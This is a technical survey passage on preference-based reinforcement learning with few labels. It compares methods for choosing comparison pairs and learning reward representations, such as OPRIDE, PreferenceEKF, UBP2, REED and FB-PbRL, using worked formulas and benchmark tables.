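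A ranking of methods obtained with a scripted teacher may not hold for people. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that older methods did better with scripted teachers than with people on some easy tasks, and warns that scripted evaluation can mislead. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one baseline did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, while another baseline and the paper's own method performed about the same with both.

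### Random choice, disagreement and information

Random choice, also called uniform sampling, draws pairs from the stored behaviour with equal probability. It is the natural baseline because it needs no uncertainty estimate.

Disagreement sampling starts with a large random batch of pairs. For each pair, several reward models (three in B-Pref) predict the probability that the labeller will prefer the first segment. The program then sends the labeller the pairs whose predictions have the highest variance.

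Information-based choice also starts from the predictions of several models, but it takes into account how noisy the answer will be. If model $m$ predicts a probability $p_m$ and the average over $M$ models is $\bar p$, the expected information from the answer is

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which is 1 bit for even odds and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the part that would remain if we knew which model was right. With two models, the rules compare as follows:

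| Predictions of the two models | Variance | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 and 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.53 |

Disagreement sampling rates the second and third pairs equally, but the third provides three times as much information because its answer is less noisy. A simpler rule, which picks the pairs where a single model's prediction has the highest entropy, would rank the first pair first even though both models agree on it.

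Lee and colleagues tested rules for choosing pairs on Quadruped, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons and ten runs per rule. Disagreement sampling and the entropy rule both beat random choice, but picking pairs for variety did not. The Equal teacher labeled more pairs as ties under the two successful rules than under the others, so those rules did better with fewer firm answers. A person might guess on such pairs instead of calling a tie, which could shrink the advantage.

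### OPRIDE and comparisons that affect the policy

OPRIDE, whose error bound appeared among the mathematical results, is an offline method designed to work with very few labels. Yang and colleagues argue against choosing pairs by disagreement about rewards, because much of that disagreement concerns behaviour that no good policy would choose. In their example, two actions lead to a dead end and have very uncertain rewards, while two others lead to a promising state and have known rewards. Disagreement sampling would compare the two dead-end actions, although the answer could not change which policy is best.

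OPRIDE therefore looks at disagreement about value, meaning the total reward that an agent can expect from a state onwards. For each new comparison, it does the following:

1. It trains several reward models on resampled versions of the labels collected so far.
2. It trains a value function for each reward model on the stored behaviour, using an offline algorithm called IQL.
3. It picks the pair of segments that maximises

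$$\left| \big(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\big) - \big(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\big) \right|$$

where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are two of the value functions. Suppose $V_i$ rates the segments at 8 and 3, and $V_j$ rates them at 5 and 6. The expression is $|3-(-3)| = 6$, and a comparison would help to settle which value function is right. If $V_j$ had rated them at 5 and 0, the expression would be zero. The two functions would then differ only by a constant, which comparisons cannot reveal anyway.

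After the last comparison, OPRIDE scores the whole dataset with the average of the reward models and trains a policy on it. Errors in a reward learned from ten labels can add up over many steps, so the method discounts the future more heavily where the value estimates disagree:

$$\hat\gamma(s,a) = \begin{cases} 0.7 & \text{if the variance of the value estimates is in the top 30\% of the batch} \\ 0.99 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

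If the next state has an estimated value of 50, it contributes 35 at an uncertain step instead of 49.5. This makes the estimate more conservative as long as later rewards are positive.

Yang and colleagues tested OPRIDE on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot walks through a maze. Each Meta-World dataset had 1,000 recorded attempts. A hand-written controller with added noise produced 50 of them, and a version that took random actions 80% of the time produced the other 950. Every method received ten comparisons of 50-step segments per task, and the researchers trained every policy with IQL.

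The baselines were OPRL, which uses disagreement sampling; the reward model from *Preference Transformer* (PT), whose network OPRIDE also uses; PT with PDS, a method that penalises uncertain rewards; and IDRL, an information-based method. Scores are averages over five runs, normalised so that 100 is roughly expert level.

| Task | OPRL | PT | PT + PDS | IDRL | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lever-pull | 63.2 | 49.2 | 51.7 | 33.1 | 51.8 |
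| peg-insert-side | 3.5 | 16.8 | 12.4 | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| plate-slide | 77.4 | 4.9 | 37.3 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| push | 10.6 | 16.7 | 1.8 | 30.7 | 59.1 |
| push-back | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 14.0 | 17.7 |
| push-wall | 7.4 | 74.8 | 3.4 | 89.2 | 102.2 |
| reach | 63.5 | 82.0 | 84.3 | 75.8 | 88.0 |
| soccer | 34.3 | 51.3 | 41.5 | 44.3 | 45.4 |
| sweep-into | 37.1 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 63.1 | 71.6 |
| sweep | 6.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 73.0 | 78.5 |
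| AntMaze umaze | 76.3 | 77.5 | 84.5 | 85.5 | 87.5 |
| AntMaze umaze-diverse | 72.5 | 68.0 | 78.0 | 69.1 | 73.1 |
| AntMaze medium-play | 0.0 | 63.5 | 72.5 | 63.8 | 62.2 |
| AntMaze medium-diverse | 0.0 | 63.5 | 58.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| AntMaze large-play | 7.3 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 18.7 | 27.5 |
| AntMaze large-diverse | 6.9 | 23.5 | 8.5 | 14.3 | 21.5 |

The paper reports an average of 65.3 for OPRIDE on the ten Meta-World tasks, but the per-task scores average 67.3. IDRL averages 57.0. Across the 24 Meta-World tasks in an appendix, which include these ten, the scores average 61.3 for OPRIDE and 52.5 for IDRL. OPRIDE's lead is smaller on AntMaze, at 56.8 to 52.8, and it scored highest in only three of the six mazes.

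An ablation, which swaps out one part of a method at a time, suggests that most of the gain comes from the choice of pairs. With the discount schedule kept, random pairs averaged 58.1 over seven Meta-World tasks, disagreement sampling 56.8, and the value-difference rule 83.5. Disagreement sampling scored higher than random choice on three tasks and lower on four. Most of the value-difference rule's lead came from a few tasks. On peg-insert-side, random pairs scored 13.8, disagreement sampling 9.7, and the value-difference rule 79.0, but on reach the scores were 83.3, 86.6 and 88.0.

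The evidence for the discount schedule is weaker. With random pairs, it averaged 58.1 against 46.6 for PDS. Yang and colleagues also directly compare lowering the discount with penalising the reward, and lowering the discount scores much higher. But the scores listed for the reward penalty are identical to those for PDS with random pairs, so the two methods in that comparison seem to have also differed in how pairs were chosen.

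Ten comparisons were not always enough. On a task called hammer, OPRIDE scored 50.3 with ten comparisons, 75.9 with 20 and 79.9 with 100. Yang and colleagues also ran a small test with people, in which 15 evaluators each made 50 comparisons per Atari game. OPRIDE scored highest in all five games. In Breakout, for example, it scored 257 and IDRL scored 154. Because this test used up to 750 comparisons per game, it does not show that ten human comparisons would be enough.

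### Good policies from wrong rewards

A policy trained offline can do well even if its reward model has learned nothing. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, many with deliberately wrong rewards: zero everywhere, random numbers, or the true reward with its sign reversed. On many standard datasets, the policies trained on wrong rewards were good, and a few were better than policies trained on the true reward.

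One reason is that an offline algorithm cannot try actions missing from its data, so it usually treats them as bad. A policy trained this way tends to stay within the recorded behaviour for as long as possible, which Li and colleagues call the survival instinct. The other reason is that recorded behaviour is often biased towards success. If recordings of a hopping robot stop when it falls, then falling takes the robot outside the data, and the agent learns to stay upright even with a reward of zero.

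The effect depends on the dataset. For the simulated robot HalfCheetah, every recording lasts 1,000 steps, so length doesn't indicate quality, and training with wrong rewards mostly worked no better than imitating the data. Agents also needed a better reward when the dataset contained very varied behaviour, because such data covers many ways of acting, some of them poor.

Yang and colleagues ran the same control on seven of their tasks, with these results:

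| Task | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward | OPRIDE, ten comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee-push | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 59.4 |
| disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 26.6 |
| hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 50.3 |
| push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 59.1 |
| push-wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 102.2 |
| soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 45.4 |
| sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 78.5 |

Compared with the zero-reward control, the learned reward raises the score by 49.5 points on sweep but by only 1.6 on push, which is less than the variation between runs. In the separate test of different label budgets, OPRIDE scored 50.9 on push with 10 comparisons, which is below the zero-reward control, and 76.8 with 20. OPRIDE gains less than five points on hammer, push and soccer over the best wrong reward for each task, which is a demanding standard.

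OPRL scored lower than the zero-reward control on six of these seven tasks, including 10.6 against 57.5 on push. A reward model trained on ten poorly chosen comparisons can evidently be worse than having no reward model, and some of OPRIDE's lead over OPRL comes from avoiding this problem.

Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a routine check on offline results. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) had already used a similar check to choose its tasks. It replaced the reward with zero or the dataset average, and used the drop in performance to find tasks where a learned reward matters. Without such a control, a high policy score after ten comparisons may be due more to the dataset than to the labels.

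### PreferenceEKF and uncertainty in a small subspace

Choosing pairs by how informative their labels would be requires many plausible reward models, and training each one separately is slow. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, propose PreferenceEKF, which gets them with less computation. It keeps a probability distribution over the weights of one network and samples reward models from it.

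For a network with 5,000 weights, a full table of how the uncertainties are related would have 25 million entries. PreferenceEKF reduces this by letting the weights vary in only 200 directions, which needs 40,000 entries. It works as follows:

1. It trains the full network on a small set of warm-up comparisons and records how the weights move.
2. It finds the 200 directions that best capture this movement. Every later network has weights $\theta = Az + \theta_*$, where $\theta_*$ is the result of the warm-up, $A$ contains the directions and $z$ is a vector of 200 numbers.
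3. It starts with a bell-shaped distribution over $z$ and draws 100 reward models from it.
4. It asks about the pair with the highest expected information, then updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter.

The Kalman filter is a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. Here it estimates the vector $z$, with each label as a measurement. The estimate hardly moves if the model gave the observed answer a probability of 0.9, but if the probability was 0.1, the estimate moves a lot, mostly in directions that are still uncertain. The filter uses each label once, whereas the other methods in the comparison retrain on all earlier labels after every answer.

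Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, with 60 comparisons per task and 12 runs each. A scripted teacher labeled the pairs, with errors that followed the Bradley–Terry model. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out preferences as well as or better than four alternatives, including an ensemble of five networks. It was about five times as fast as the ensemble and more than 40 times as fast as the slowest method. It still predicted best when limited to five sampled models instead of 100.

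At this budget, information-based choice was the only rule that matched or beat random choice for all five methods. Disagreement and entropy each did worse than random choice for at least one method.

The final policies were about equally good for all the methods of training the reward model, and matched or fell slightly short of policies trained on the true reward. This is weak evidence about the reward models, because Li and colleagues obtained good policies from wrong rewards on several of these D4RL datasets. Predictions of held-out preferences are a better test here. None of the methods predicted preferences well when the labels came from a crowd of human annotators. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between annotators that a single bell-shaped distribution cannot represent.

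### UBP2 and planning to reduce uncertainty

OPRIDE and PreferenceEKF choose from behaviour that already exists. UBP2, by Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, also chooses what behaviour to produce. Its agent learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, imagines many possible action sequences, and gives each a score:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\left(\mu^r_t + \lambda_r\sigma^r_t + \lambda_d\sigma^d_t\right) + \gamma^H\left(\mu^q_H + \lambda_q\sigma^q_H\right)$$

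Here $\mu^r$ is the predicted reward and $\mu^q$ is the predicted value of everything after the $H$ planned steps. The $\sigma$ terms measure uncertainty about the reward ($r$), the environment's response ($d$) and the later value ($q$), and the weights $\lambda$ change during training. The agent takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence, then plans again. High uncertainty raises the score, so the agent seeks out behaviour it cannot yet predict or evaluate.

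UBP2 then ranks pairs from all of this stored behaviour and requests labels for those with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty about that reward. When the label budget runs out, the agent stops planning and follows a learned policy.

Nabail and colleagues compared UBP2 with three alternatives on ten Meta-World tasks, using a scripted teacher and between 5 and 15 runs per task. The label budgets followed earlier work. B-Pref's budgets for Meta-World were 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons, at least a thousand times OPRIDE's. Success rates were averaged over a million steps of training, so methods that learned earlier scored higher. UBP2 averaged 76.1%, compared with 60.8% for RUNE and 61.6% for MRN, neither of which uses a model of the environment. UBP2's planner without the uncertainty terms or any special choice of pairs reached 62.6%.

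The largest gain over that plain planner was on sweep-into, at 36.4% against 1.1%, but RUNE reached 35.5% on the same task. Removing one part of UBP2 at a time gave these averages:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full UBP2 | 76.1% |
| Without reward uncertainty in planning | 75.5% |
| Without value uncertainty in planning | 74.3% |
| Without uncertainty about the environment in planning | 69.8% |
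| Without the special choice of pairs | 69.3% |

Of the three planning terms, only uncertainty about the reward comes directly from the labels, and it contributes almost nothing. Success on the door-opening task rose from 70.7% to 84.5% without it. Much of the benefit of planning comes from exploring the environment faster, which saves steps but not necessarily labels. The choice of pairs does appear to save labels, since it adds nearly seven points with the same number of labels.

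### Uncertainty estimates from the first few labels

Before any labels arrive, reward models in an ensemble differ only because they started from different random weights, so their disagreement is unrelated to what people prefer. This may help explain why disagreement sampling beat random choice with 1,000 or more comparisons in B-Pref but not with ten in the OPRIDE ablation. The two experiments also used different tasks, and B-Pref trained agents online.

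According to Yang and colleagues, each of the OPRL baseline's seven networks started with one randomly chosen comparison, and three rounds of active selection added three more, one per round. The total is ten only if every network had its own random pair, so only three of the ten comparisons were chosen by disagreement. The ablation is therefore the better evidence on disagreement sampling at this budget.

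OPRIDE has the same problem at the start. It uses only two reward models, and after one label both resampled datasets contain the same single answer. But its value functions also reflect the 1,000 recorded attempts, so from the start they distinguish actions that lead to different places from actions that lead to the same one. That may be why its choices were useful so soon. Replacing only the first few chosen pairs with random ones would test this explanation.

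The researchers choose PreferenceEKF's initial uncertainty, and the 200 directions come from the warm-up labels. The algorithm lists these labels separately from the budget of 60, so the method uses more than 60 labels in total. If the warm-up pairs never involve some aspect of behaviour, such as falling, the model may be unable to learn about it later using those directions. Zhou and Biyik found that random directions often work well without any warm-up. Learned directions worked well in small subspaces, but random ones could match or beat them as the number of directions grew.

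UBP2 depends least on early labels, because its model of the environment learns from every step the agent takes. That model already has data when the first comparisons arrive, and uncertainty about the environment can guide exploration while the reward model's predictions are still close to chance. Early labels matter more for how UBP2 chooses pairs, since it favours segments with a high predicted reward and early predictions may be wrong. Nabail and colleagues found that UBP2 still worked with fewer comparisons on two tasks, but they did not test it with as few as ten.

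## Simulation experiments on representations learned from unlabelled behaviour

Even a well-chosen pair of segments is of little use if the reward model's representation does not separate them. How much this matters depends on the model's encoder, which turns behaviour into a vector, and its head, which turns the vector into a score.

### How distance limits the score gap

Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the vectors of two segments and $h$ the head. For a smooth head there is a number $K$, the Lipschitz constant, such that

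$$|h(z_1) - h(z_2)| \le K\, \lVert z_1 - z_2 \rVert$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, predicting that 90% of labellers prefer one segment requires a score gap of 2.2. If the vectors lie 0.05 apart, $K$ must be at least 44.

The simplest head is linear, $h(z) = w \cdot z$, and its Lipschitz constant is the length of $w$. One training step on a label $\mu$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the score gap by

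$$\eta\,(\mu - p)\,\lVert z_1 - z_2 \rVert^2$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave before the step. Suppose the weights start at zero, the learning rate is 1 and the labeller prefers the first segment.

| Distance between the vectors | Score gap after one step | New prediction | Length of $w$ needed to predict 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00125 | 0.5003 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.53 | 4.4 |
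| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 1.1 |

Many more steps on the same label would eventually make $w$ long enough, but a longer $w$ also magnifies every other difference in that direction. If $w$ has length 44, two equally good segments that lie 0.2 apart in that direction get a score gap of 8.8, which corresponds to a near-certain preference for one of them.

The units of distance are arbitrary, so the distance between the two members of a pair is meaningful only in comparison with other pairs. Most reward models add up the rewards of single steps, so a small difference that lasts for 50 steps is counted 50 times, while a single bad step is counted once.

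Training a deep network on labels can also change the vectors, but the problem of similar vectors is worst at the start, when there are hardly any labels. An untrained agent behaves aimlessly, so its segments are already similar, and an encoder with random weights gives similar inputs similar vectors, even when the differences matter to people.

### Exploring before the first question

PEBBLE's label-free exploration makes the behaviour more varied and leaves the encoder alone. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent trains on the reward

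$$r(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{(k)} \rVert$$

where $s_t^{(k)}$ is the $k$th nearest of the states visited so far, so unfamiliar states earn more. The formula measures distance between raw states, such as joint positions, and involves no learned representation.

Lee and colleagues added the parts of PEBBLE one at a time on Quadruped, with 1,400 comparisons and ten runs. Rescoring old experience improved results greatly, and adding exploration then sped up learning and improved final performance. Exploration also helped the 2017 method on Quadruped and on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot.

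Part of this gain comes from the policy having already practised moving. The experiment also leaves out a likely benefit, because people find purposeful clips easier to compare than aimless ones, a difference that doesn't affect a scripted teacher. In a small test, the researchers labelled the clips themselves and taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 for a backflip, though neither team looked for the minimum.

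### Pseudo-labels and cropped segments

A year later, *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added pseudo-labels to PEBBLE. These are the reward model's own predictions of which behaviour in an unlabelled pair a person would prefer. If the model's confidence exceeds a threshold (0.99 on most tasks, 0.999 on a few), *SURF* adds the prediction to the training data as if a labeller had given it.

SURF also crops each segment in a pair to a shorter stretch and keeps the label, since a labeller who prefers one clip will probably also prefer a slightly shifted version of it. The label can be wrong if cropping removes the decisive moment, such as a fall.

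On a window-opening task, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. On Walker with 100 comparisons, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved on PEBBLE, and using both worked best. Park and colleagues tested budgets from 50 to 400 comparisons on Walker and found the largest gains at 50 and 100.

SURF does not solve the problem of distance, however. A confidence of 0.99 requires a score gap of 4.6, so SURF gives pseudo-labels only to pairs that the model already scores far apart. These labels can sharpen a distinction that the model has begun to learn, but pairs with close scores don't receive them.

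If a reward model learns the wrong preferences from its first labels, training on its own predictions reinforces the mistake. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested SURF offline with ten labels per task. SURF raised the success rate on a door-opening task from 36.8% to 74.4%, but on one dataset of a hopping robot it lowered the score from 36.5 to 9.3.

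### Predicting what happens next

In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained the encoder itself on unlabelled behaviour. Their method, REED, encodes a state and an action into one vector. One linear layer predicts the encoding of the next state from this vector, and another computes a reward from the same vector.

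Suppose a robot can put its foot down in two slightly different ways, one of which makes it slip. The current states look alike, but the encoder has to give the two cases different vectors to predict their different next states. Before each round of questions, the encoder trains on every step the agent has taken, so it can learn such differences without labels.

REED comes in two versions. The distillation version is trained to make the predicted vector point in the same direction as the actual one. The contrastive version is also trained to pick out the true next state from a set of others, which pushes the vectors of different states apart. Metcalf and colleagues added both to PEBBLE and used a scripted teacher that never makes mistakes. The scores are averages over ten runs, and a score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward.

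| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | MRN | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Walker, walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Quadruped, walk | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Quadruped, walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Cheetah, run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
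| Cheetah, run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Button press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.59 | collapsed | 0.65 |
| Button press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.35 | collapsed | 0.49 |
| Sweep into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.28 | collapsed | 0.47 |
| Sweep into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.22 | collapsed | 0.21 |

According to the paper's summary, REED does as well with 50 labels as existing methods do with 500. REED with 50 labels scored higher than PEBBLE with 500 on Quadruped (0.65 against 0.56), but lower on Walker (0.66 against 0.74) and Cheetah (0.70 against 0.86). When both had 50 labels, REED scored much higher than PEBBLE, except on Quadruped, where the contrastive version of REED scored lower.

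To check whether any additional training task would help, Metcalf and colleagues trained a control encoder to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same image. On Walker, this raised the score about fourfold with 1,000 comparisons but made almost no difference with 50 (5.6% of the true-reward score, against 5.5% without it). REED scored higher than both the control and the baseline at every budget, so when labels are few, its gain seems to come from predicting what happens next.

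The last four rows show collapse, in which a network maps different inputs to nearly the same vector. Observations in the robot-arm tasks are very similar, so the distillation version can make its predictions match by giving every state the same vector and ignoring the action. This leaves the head with no useful information. The contrastive version avoids collapse because it has to distinguish between states. Collapse did not occur when the inputs were images instead of numerical states.

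Later methods moved towards encoders with much more pretraining. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes ROVED, which starts from a model that places images and sentences in a shared space. ROVED adapts this model with a few labels and by training added layers to predict which action connects two successive images. The model then labels pairs by how well the images match a description of the task, and a person or a larger model labels only the uncertain pairs. Ghosh and colleagues report that ROVED matched PEBBLE on Meta-World tasks with 50 to 80% fewer labels from the person or larger model.

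### FB-PbRL and the search for one latent vector

REED's encoder predicts one step ahead, whereas forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier proposed in 2021, describe an action by everything likely to follow it. Yang, Hsu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind OPRIDE, used these representations to build FB-PbRL in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026).

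The starting point is the successor measure $M(s,a,s')$. It gives the expected number of future visits to state $s'$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The value of an action is the sum of these visits, each multiplied by the reward at that state. The method approximates the successor measure by the product of two learned vectors:

$$M(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$$

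The forward vector $F$ describes where an action leads, and the backward vector $B$ describes a state as a destination. The vector $z$ specifies a task, and a policy trained alongside takes $z$ as an input. Summing over future states gives the value of an action under any reward $r$:

$$Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^\top z, \qquad z = \mathbb{E}\left[B(s)\,r(s)\right]$$

The average is over the recorded states. Pretraining learns $F$, $B$ and the policy without rewards. After that, a new task requires only its $z$, a vector of 50 or 100 numbers in these experiments.

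FB-PbRL finds $z$ from comparisons. It represents each segment by $z_\sigma$, the average of $B$ over its steps, and minimises

$$L(z) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{z^\top z_\sigma^+}}{e^{z^\top z_\sigma^+} + e^{z^\top z_\sigma^-}}\right]$$

where $z_\sigma^+$ belongs to the preferred segment and $z_\sigma^-$ to the other. Suppose the latent space has two dimensions, and the preferred and rejected segments lie at (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.4). With $z = (1, 0)$ the score gap is 0.6 and the predicted preference is 0.65. With $z = (0, 1)$ the gap is −0.1 and the prediction is 0.48, so this label moves $z$ towards the first direction.

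This is the logistic regression on feature differences from the mathematical results, with features learned in pretraining. The loss is convex in $z$ as long as $B$ stays fixed, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. In practice, the algorithm also fixes the length of $z$. Vectors of a fixed length form a sphere, which is not a convex set, so the guarantee applies only without this constraint.

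The formula assumes that the coordinates of $B$ are uncorrelated and equally large on average. Pretraining includes a penalty that pushes $B$ towards satisfying this assumption. The penalty also discourages $B$ from collapsing to a constant, since a constant $B$ would violate the assumption.

Pretraining has to serve every possible task, so the vector that the search finds may lie far from any behaviour in the data. FB-PbRL therefore has a second stage that repeats the following steps:

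1. Update $F$ and $B$ on recorded steps, using the current $z$.
2. Update $B$ and $z$ on the comparisons, which pulls preferred segments towards $z$ and pushes rejected ones away.
3. Update the policy for the current $z$.

### What the frozen and fine-tuned versions achieved

Yang and colleagues tested both versions on four simulated bodies: Cheetah, Walker, Quadruped, and PointMass, a point that moves through a maze of four rooms. For each, they used 5 million steps recorded from an agent that had explored without a task. They chose this kind of data partly to avoid the survival instinct that Li and colleagues had described. For each task, a scripted teacher compared 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments. The table gives the highest score among five other offline methods (DPPO, OPPO, OPRL, CLARIFY and LiRE), then the scores for FB-PbRL with frozen and with fine-tuned representations. The maximum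 possible score is 1,000.

| Task | Best other method | FB-PbRL, frozen | FB-PbRL, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 115.1 | 207.6 | 249.5 |
| Cheetah, run backward | 135.6 | 160.7 | 333.9 |
| Cheetah, walk | 446.5 | 665.9 | 920.3 |
| Cheetah, walk backward | 589.7 | 660.4 | 983.3 |
| Walker, walk | 219.6 | 714.3 | 961.5 |
| Walker, stand | 436.5 | 677.7 | 980.3 |
| Walker, run | 96.4 | 282.8 | 503.7 |
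| Walker, flip | 267.4 | 458.7 | 606.0 |
| Quadruped, run | 457.8 | 503.4 | 589.9 |
| Quadruped, walk | 420.6 | 606.1 | 944.2 |
| Quadruped, stand | 917.9 | 886.1 | 991.1 |
| Quadruped, jump | 728.1 | 658.1 | 862.2 |
| PointMass, top left | 558.1 | 70.2 | 926.6 |
| PointMass, top right | 399.7 | 77.8 | 597.8 |
| PointMass, bottom left | 369.0 | 116.7 | 752.8 |
| PointMass, bottom right | 78.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |

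The frozen column is the best test here of a representation learned before any labels, because the comparisons determine nothing except $z$. It beats the other methods on ten of the 16 tasks. On the three walking and running bodies it reaches roughly 70 to 80% of the fine-tuned average, but on PointMass only 12%. (The paper prints a frozen average of 344.7 for Cheetah, but the four scores average 423.7.)

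The plain forward-backward method helps to show whether the labels or the representation limited the frozen version. Both methods keep the representation frozen, but the plain method computes $z$ from the true rewards of 10,000 recorded steps.

| Body | Frozen, $z$ from true rewards | Frozen, $z$ from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 385.6 | 423.7 |
| Walker | 719.9 | 533.4 |
| Quadruped | 561.7 | 663.4 |
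| PointMass | 398.5 | 69.1 |

On Cheetah and Quadruped, the comparisons specified the task at least as well as true rewards did, so the pretrained model probably limited performance. On Walker and PointMass, the comparisons specified the task much less well than true rewards did.

Fitting an ordinary reward model to the comparisons first and using its scores during fine-tuning worked less well than FB-PbRL with fine-tuning. It averaged 536.6 on Cheetah, 600.6 on Walker and 714.1 on Quadruped, compared with 621.8, 762.9 and 846.9 for FB-PbRL. The training schedules differed somewhat, which may account for part of the difference.

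### Fewer labels, missing data and noisy labels

Yang and colleagues also cut the number of comparisons on Quadruped from 2,000 to 200, and the average score fell by only about 10%. On Walker, their method used fewer than 500 comparisons and scored no more than 10% lower than PSM. PSM is also pretrained, but it uses true rewards to specify the task.

These tests used a different set of comparisons, all drawn from the same 400 segments of 25 steps. Each segment appears in ten pairs on average with 2,000 comparisons, and in one with 200. The extra 1,800 labels therefore added no new behaviour, which may be one reason they made so little difference. The final score is also a coarse measure of the error in $z$. By the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate, a tenfold cut in labels should roughly triple that error, yet the policy did almost as well.

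In PointMass, scores were much lower where the unlabelled data were sparse. The exploring agent always started in the top-left room, spent most of its time there, and rarely reached the bottom-right room. Fine-tuned FB-PbRL scored 926.6 when the goal was in the top-left room and 6.2 when it was in the bottom-right room.

Yang and colleagues tested the method's assumption that true rewards are linear in the pretrained features. The errors were small on every task and smallest on the bottom-right task. But if almost none of the recorded steps earn a reward on that task, predicting zero everywhere would also give a tiny error, so the small error would not show that the reward is linear in the features. An online version of FB-PbRL, which gathers its own data, scored more than twice as high as the 2017 method on Quadruped.

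The results with human labels are mixed. On Pen-human, where a simulated hand turns a pen and the data come from human demonstrations, FB-PbRL scored 70.2 and DPPO 76.3, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On Pen-cloned, where the data come from a policy that imitates people, FB-PbRL scored 89.0 and DPPO 75.1. On a button-pressing task with 200 human comparisons, FB-PbRL scored about the same as LiRE (71.2% and 70.0%).

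Yang and colleagues suggest that Pen-human had too little data for pretraining. They also found that 60% of its 100 human labels contradicted the true reward, as did 55% of the labels for Pen-cloned. A policy that scores 70 or more after training on labels that are mostly wrong has probably learned mainly from the recorded behaviour. For these tasks, the researchers also added a term that rewards imitation of the data. Neither Pen result therefore provides much evidence about label efficiency, and a zero-reward control would help show how much the labels contributed.

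### Spreading ten labels with a video model

VOTP, the method Luu and colleagues propose, takes its representation from a video network trained on a large collection of narrated clips of everyday human activities, not on data from the task. VOTP leaves this network unchanged and uses it to infer labels for 10,000 to 50,000 unlabelled pairs from ten labelled pairs.

It does this by optimal transport, a way of matching two sets of points at the lowest total distance. Suppose a labeller preferred segment A to segment B, and segments U and V have no label. Each segment has a mass of 0.5, and the transport plan moves the mass of A and B onto U and V. If U looks more like A and V more like B, the plan might be:

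| | To U | To V |
|---|---|---|
| From A | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| From B | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The strength of the pseudo-label, on a scale from −1 to 1, is $(0.4 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 0.1)/0.25 = 0.6$ in favour of U. With ten labelled pairs, VOTP combines such terms from all ten. It discards pseudo-labels weaker than a threshold, which Luu and colleagues set between 0.15 and 0.45 depending on the task.

If U and V nearly coincide in the video model's latent space, the plan splits the mass almost evenly. With shares of 0.26 and 0.24, for example, the strength is 0.04 and the pair gets no label. Like SURF, VOTP labels only pairs that some representation already separates, but VOTP's representation does not depend on the first few labels, so early mistakes cannot compound in the same way.

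Luu and colleagues compared methods with ten labels per task on datasets from D4RL and Meta-World. The "replay" datasets contain the practice runs of a partly trained agent, and the "expert" ones mix in expert runs. The last column gives the result when a scripted teacher correctly labels all the additional pairs.

| Task | Ten labels only | SURF | LiRE | VOTP | Correct labels for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
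| Hopper, replay | 36.5 | 9.3 | 52.1 | 91.1 | 91.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 89.1 | 65.5 | 106.3 | 105.7 | 101.9 |
| Walker2d, replay | 32.4 | 64.9 | 71.3 | 66.3 | 66.9 |
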